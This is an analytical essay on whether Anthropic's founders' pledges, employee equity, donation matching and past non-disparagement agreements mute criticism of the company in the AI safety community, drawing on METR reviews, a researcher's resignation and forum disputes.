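The founders' pledged donations are uncertain. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, the share filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and does not specify when the money will go out or who will get it. The pledge also lost about $16 billion in value when the shares fell from around $97 at the close of the first day to $85 on the second. But some of the founders' wealth is already cash, because each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting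 the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Together they raised nearly $2 billion before tax, four times what Coefficient Giving spent on long-term risks in 2025.

Employees' gifts come on top of this, and Anthropic matches many of them. One employee says the company matches gifts three-to-one on up to half of their equity for relatively early staff, and one-to-one on up to a quarter for later staff. An early employee with $4 million in shares could give $2 million and Anthropic would add $6 million, for a total of $8 million. A later employee with the same holding could have $1 million in gifts matched, for a total of $2 million. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the cost of matching is large enough to appear as an expense in the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring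 2027, so for now charities are mostly responding to money they expect.

Giving the shares away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of the gift depends on the share price. If the price halved before the early employee made the gift, charities would receive $4 million less. Someone who cares little about luxury but a great deal about those charities would have a strong reason to want Anthropic to prosper, and could feel selfless about it. Karnofsky was therefore right to disclose his wife's pledge as well as her shares.

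### The comparison with drug research

The forum essay relies on an analogy with drug companies that fund the people who test their drugs. There is real evidence about the effects of such funding. The Cochrane review of industry sponsorship, which Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, pooled comparisons between company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices and studies with other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

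Differences in the usual marks of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did better than others on blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. A competent and honest-looking study can evidently still lean towards its sponsor, for example because researchers chose a weak rival treatment or described the outcome favourably. This supports the forum essay's warning that sincerity does not protect against capture.

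The numbers from medicine don't apply directly to AI safety. A drug company usually pays for a particular study of its own product and often helps to design it, while an Anthropic employee who gives to a non-profit may have no say in its research. A safety report that Anthropic writes about its own model is closer to a sponsored trial. A drug company also wants to hear that its drug is safe, but many Anthropic employees fear AI and might willingly fund research with alarming results, provided the results don't single out their employer or imply that it should stop. Some of the gap in medicine may also arise because companies choose to test products that are likely to work. Nobody has made a similar comparison of AI safety research by source of funding, so the size and direction of any bias there are unknown.

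### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Transformer's article on Anthropic's donors, for example, states which of the funders it discusses also fund Transformer. Readers then know to make some allowance for bias, but not how much.

Refusing equity goes further, but a person who does so still has the salary and the friendships. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 wrote down in advance what would make them quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. They also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Such a list protects against gradual rationalisation only if its conditions are clear. A reader asked what could still count as a violation after Anthropic had rewritten the policy, and the employee had earlier declined to publish the full list.

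Jason proposed a firewall between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the staff who choose the grants. It could stop a donor from vetoing a grant to a critic, but staff could still guess what the donor would like. In March 2026 Transformer found no published rule on donations from AI companies' employees at three likely recipients, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the research non-profit FAR AI. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies themselves.

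METR, which has criticised Anthropic's risk reporting, has one of the strictest rules on donations. In March it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. An ordinary Anthropic engineer could still donate in principle, although METR said it was usually stricter in practice. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

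The stricter rule also makes the forum essay's prediction about METR harder to test. If METR's budget now grows slowly, the reason may be that it turned down donations from Anthropic's employees, rather than that they chose not to give. Such rules also hurt other groups. Habryka observed that when METR and the Alignment Research Center avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest, they took up much of the money available from other donors, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

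METR still relies on the companies it assesses. It says that it makes significant use of free tokens, meaning free use of the companies' models, and that developers have given it access for its evaluations. A company could withdraw either. METR's donors include pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which Transformer expects to attract money from Anthropic's staff. If an employee gives to such a fund and its managers then choose METR, it isn't obvious that the employee directed the gift.

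## Is public criticism of Anthropic in fact muted?

METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its work, yet it criticises the company in public, as do many others. That doesn't prove that nobody is holding back, because nobody can count the criticisms people keep to themselves. If thirty researchers publicly urged Anthropic to stop training stronger models, readers would see the same thirty posts whether only those thirty held that view or three hundred did and most kept quiet.

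Muting could still show up as critics speaking only under pseudonyms or after leaving the company, or as the community forgiving Anthropic for things it condemns at OpenAI. It could also be limited to certain subjects, since someone can talk freely about human extinction and still avoid saying that Anthropic should stop.

### Critics who spoke openly

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report partly covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The public version said the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading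 indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

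METR published these criticisms under terms that gave Anthropic some control. The company could have vetoed or redacted the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But in November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's verdict. A veto might also make reviewers more cautious even if the company never used it.

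Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has replied in detail to at least one critic. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for a living, listed nine of Anthropic's recent actions that he thought fit poorly with its stated concern for safety. They included weakening the Responsible Scaling Policy and sending Congress a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply, in which he defended most of the actions and accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of them better. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". Anthropic risks little by inviting criticism from people who don't want a job there, and the invitation may not reassure those who do.

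Mowshowitz, whose independence Elmore doubts, is sympathetic to Anthropic in his coverage but also criticizes it. He calls it "a frustrating company" that is sometimes "deeply disappointing", and he thought its draft bill was not clearly better than no bill. He also praises the company's bold stands and its models.

### Coxon's resignation and the protest

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a long post on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better than OpenAI's, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as careful. Huamani (2026) covered the resignation for the Associated Press, and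 within about two days the post had more than 115 million views.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees must stay six months before they own any. He still had equity in OpenAI. Coxon did not claim to expose any misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

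Coxon's case can support either side. He spoke out and drew wide attention. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months and owned none of its shares, so if ties do silence people, he should have been among the employees who found it easiest to speak.

The reactions of two colleagues who stayed are harder to fit with that theory. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed that staff believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Neither went as far as Coxon, who urged researchers at the labs to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly continuing their work.

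Nolan also notes that Anthropic had largely avoided public resignations of this kind, and that most earlier rebukes targeted OpenAI. Anthropic may have given its staff less to object to, or its staff may have been more reluctant to object. The number of resignations alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

By November the criticism had spread well beyond a single employee. Nolan reported in *Fortune* that prominent people in AI safety had openly broken with Anthropic before its share listing. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told *Fortune* that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied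 that the company remained committed to putting safety first and wanted firms to compete on safety.

Adler's remark is public criticism, but it suggests that some researchers he knows say this to him and not to the press. *Fortune*'s account of life inside the company likewise relies on three former employees and two other people whom it does not name.

### What forum votes can show

Forum users often upvote criticism of Anthropic. burner2's post on the company's candour about effective altruism reached 283 karma and drew 88 comments. The EA Forum has also featured one of Elmore's posts. These responses suggest that the community is not trying to suppress such criticism.

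But voting is anonymous on both forums, and burner2 is a pseudonym, so a high score could mean that many readers agree with a criticism that few of them would sign. Established users' votes can also count for more, so karma doesn't show how many readers agreed.

Surveys of forum users' views on pausing AI are even weaker evidence, because people's views on a pause don't show what they think of Anthropic. Someone can support an international pause and still consider Anthropic the best of the companies. Respondents also choose to take part, so they may not represent effective altruists in general, let alone the funders and policy staff Elmore has in mind.

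### The dispute over Samin's charges

Mikhail Samin published the longest public case against Anthropic from within the AI safety community on LessWrong on 28 November 2025. He argued that the company was untrustworthy and would remain so unless its governance changed. He wrote that Amodei had given early investors, including Moskovitz, the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said did advance the frontier. Samin also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken and then kill SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and of quietly dropping promises from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

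Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute joined the discussion. One reader called the post among the most persuasive and important they had read on the site. An Anthropic employee said they were "so very tired of these threads" and had non-public information that pointed to the opposite conclusion. They said it was false that Anthropic had tried to kill SB 1047, and that the charge of watering down the bill was complicated because Anthropic had wanted a weaker version that could pass. Another reader objected that in comments like these, employees mostly ask outsiders to defer to their judgement. Readers could not check the employee's defence, though the employee may well have been unable to share more.

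The most detailed objection came from a commenter who wanted Samin to make fewer charges, prove them better, and measure each against a stated standard of behaviour. When Samin asked for examples, the commenter cited several, including his claim that Anthropic was now basically as focused on selling products as OpenAI. The commenter objected that readers couldn't tell whether Samin knew how the two companies divided their staff, computing power and executives' time, or had simply noticed that both sold products. The commenter feared that loose accusations would spread distrust without establishing that Anthropic had broken any particular standard.

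That is a reasonable request, and the post did contain at least one error of this kind. Samin presented a line as a quotation from an Anthropic employee when it was another person's recollection of a conversation. He removed it and apologised after a reader pointed this out. But the evidence for some of his other charges, including the one about non-disparagement agreements, was much firmer, and a complaint about the post as a whole doesn't rebut them.

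The commenter also admitted that such a standard makes criticism harder, and that the community had tended to trust the labs too much. They disclosed that about two-thirds of their wealth was in OpenAI shares and that they were friends with people Samin had criticised earlier. The friendships are a more plausible source of bias against Samin than the shares, which would, if anything, give the commenter a reason to welcome an attack on a rival of OpenAI.

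Another reader attributed the hostile comments to "profound cognitive dissonance", saying that effective altruists had trusted first OpenAI and then Anthropic, felt betrayed by both, and were making excuses to avoid embarrassment. Some may have been making excuses, but the same theory could be used to dismiss any defence of Anthropic, good or bad, and the reader offered no evidence about the people who had objected.

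A simpler explanation was that people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A company that sells good models and does useful safety research looks admirable if the risk is low, but reckless for intensifying the AI race if the risk is high. One participant said they had held both views of Anthropic, switching when they changed their mind about the risk. This is only one person's account, but it describes an opinion of the company changing without any change in money or friendships.

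Another Anthropic employee thought it extremely implausible that the leaders were coordinating to deceive their staff, partly because so many of them had already left OpenAI in protest at similar conduct. The employee thought ordinary failings were much more likely: mistaken or biased beliefs among the leaders, self-serving accounts that don't feel like deception, poor oversight and tasks that nobody follows up. Samin said this was closer to his view than another reader's summary, which had presented the leaders as either trustworthy or misleading their staff. So a critic and an employee agreed in public that Anthropic's leaders might be biased, though they disagreed about how much that should damage trust in the company.

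### Signs that people hold back

The best first-hand account of social pressure in Samin's post comes from a LessWrong regular who attended a happy hour with several Anthropic employees. The writer brought up Moskovitz's belief that the company had promised not to advance the frontier. Some of the employees replied that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to this. The group agreed that it was odd and moved on. The writer later called it "an extremely big deal" and regretted letting the subject drop.

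The writer found it awkward to press the point with friendly people over drinks, which is the sort of influence Elmore describes. Nobody threatened the writer or offered them anything. The writer eventually published the criticism, so in this case the social setting only delayed it. Kokotajlo and Kran also gave first-hand reports of fear, but not specifically about Anthropic.

Anonymity is harder to interpret. Samin does not name his sources for several claims, and he invited others to contact him through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Sources may fear for their jobs and friendships, or they may be bound by ordinary confidentiality. Before Claude's release, an anonymous EA Forum user asked Anthropic's staff not to release it. One commenter suspected that the staff were already weighing such considerations and doubted that an anonymous post was needed. The author then deleted most of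 the post, saying they didn't like it either but still thought the subject was important. The author may have been afraid, or may just have thought the post was bad.

Another commenter on LessWrong described how criticism could lose its force even if nobody stays silent. If accusing a respected organisation is unpleasant, the people who do it will tend to be more combative and suspicious than average. They will make more mistakes, and the organisation can fairly dismiss much of what they say. Honest and dishonest companies would give similar replies, so onlookers would learn little from the exchange.

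This argument fits parts of the record. Elmore antagonised potential allies, and the dispute over Samin's post repeatedly turned to his earlier criticisms of other people. The argument does not fit the work of METR, which had privileged access and used a measured tone but still concluded that Anthropic's public wording should have been more informative. The problem may be worst for questions that no evaluator has a contract to examine, such as whether Anthropic kept its promises to investors.

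### Non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024 it emerged that the two companies had both used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid a person, usually a departing employee, to criticise the company. Both had used agreements that also forbade the signer to reveal that the agreement existed. This similarity makes a rare comparison possible.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
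| Who was affected | Departing employees generally | Mainly people who accepted severance terms |
| What refusing put at risk | Shares that had already vested | Severance terms, but not vested shares |
| Could signers mention the agreement? | No | No, according to former signers |
| When the terms became public | May 2024 | July 2024 |
| What the company then did | Dropped the terms and released most former staff | Said it was removing the terms and would not enforce them against safety concerns |

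OpenAI's terms were harsher because they put vested shares at risk. These shares are pay that an employee has already earned, and for many people at OpenAI they were worth far more than a severance payment. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

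Anthropic's agreements became public when Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he knew of them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, that their routine use conflicted with its mission, and that it had recently begun removing them. The removal began after OpenAI's terms had caused a scandal but, by McCandlish's account, before Habryka's post. Samin's claim that Anthropic corrected course only once its own practice became known is therefore weak, although the company had said nothing publicly before that post.

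McCandlish also said that signers were free to disclose their agreements, and regretted that some earlier ones had been "unclear on this point". Habryka called this "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of explicitly forbade disclosure. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that his agreement had been very explicit about this, and said that the company had since released him from it. If these accounts are accurate, McCandlish was wrong to describe the earlier agreements as unclear.

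The outcry against OpenAI was larger, but much of the difference can be explained without considering people's ties to either company. OpenAI had threatened more people with a greater loss, and its terms became public in the same week that the two leaders of its team on controlling superintelligence resigned. Anthropic's case came second, and the company quickly promised to stop.

The two cases are most alike in the secrecy clause, and LessWrong users did not treat Anthropic leniently over it. The man who runs the site accused a co-founder of lying, and a former employee, using his own name, supported him on the facts. But neither depended on Anthropic for a job, so their frankness is weak evidence of how freely people who did would speak.

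The clearest case of silence came in the weeks between the two disclosures. While forum users were condemning OpenAI, former Anthropic employees who had signed similar terms would have broken their contracts by saying that Anthropic used them too. The contracts were enough to keep them quiet, though friendship or hopes of a grant may also have influenced some of them.
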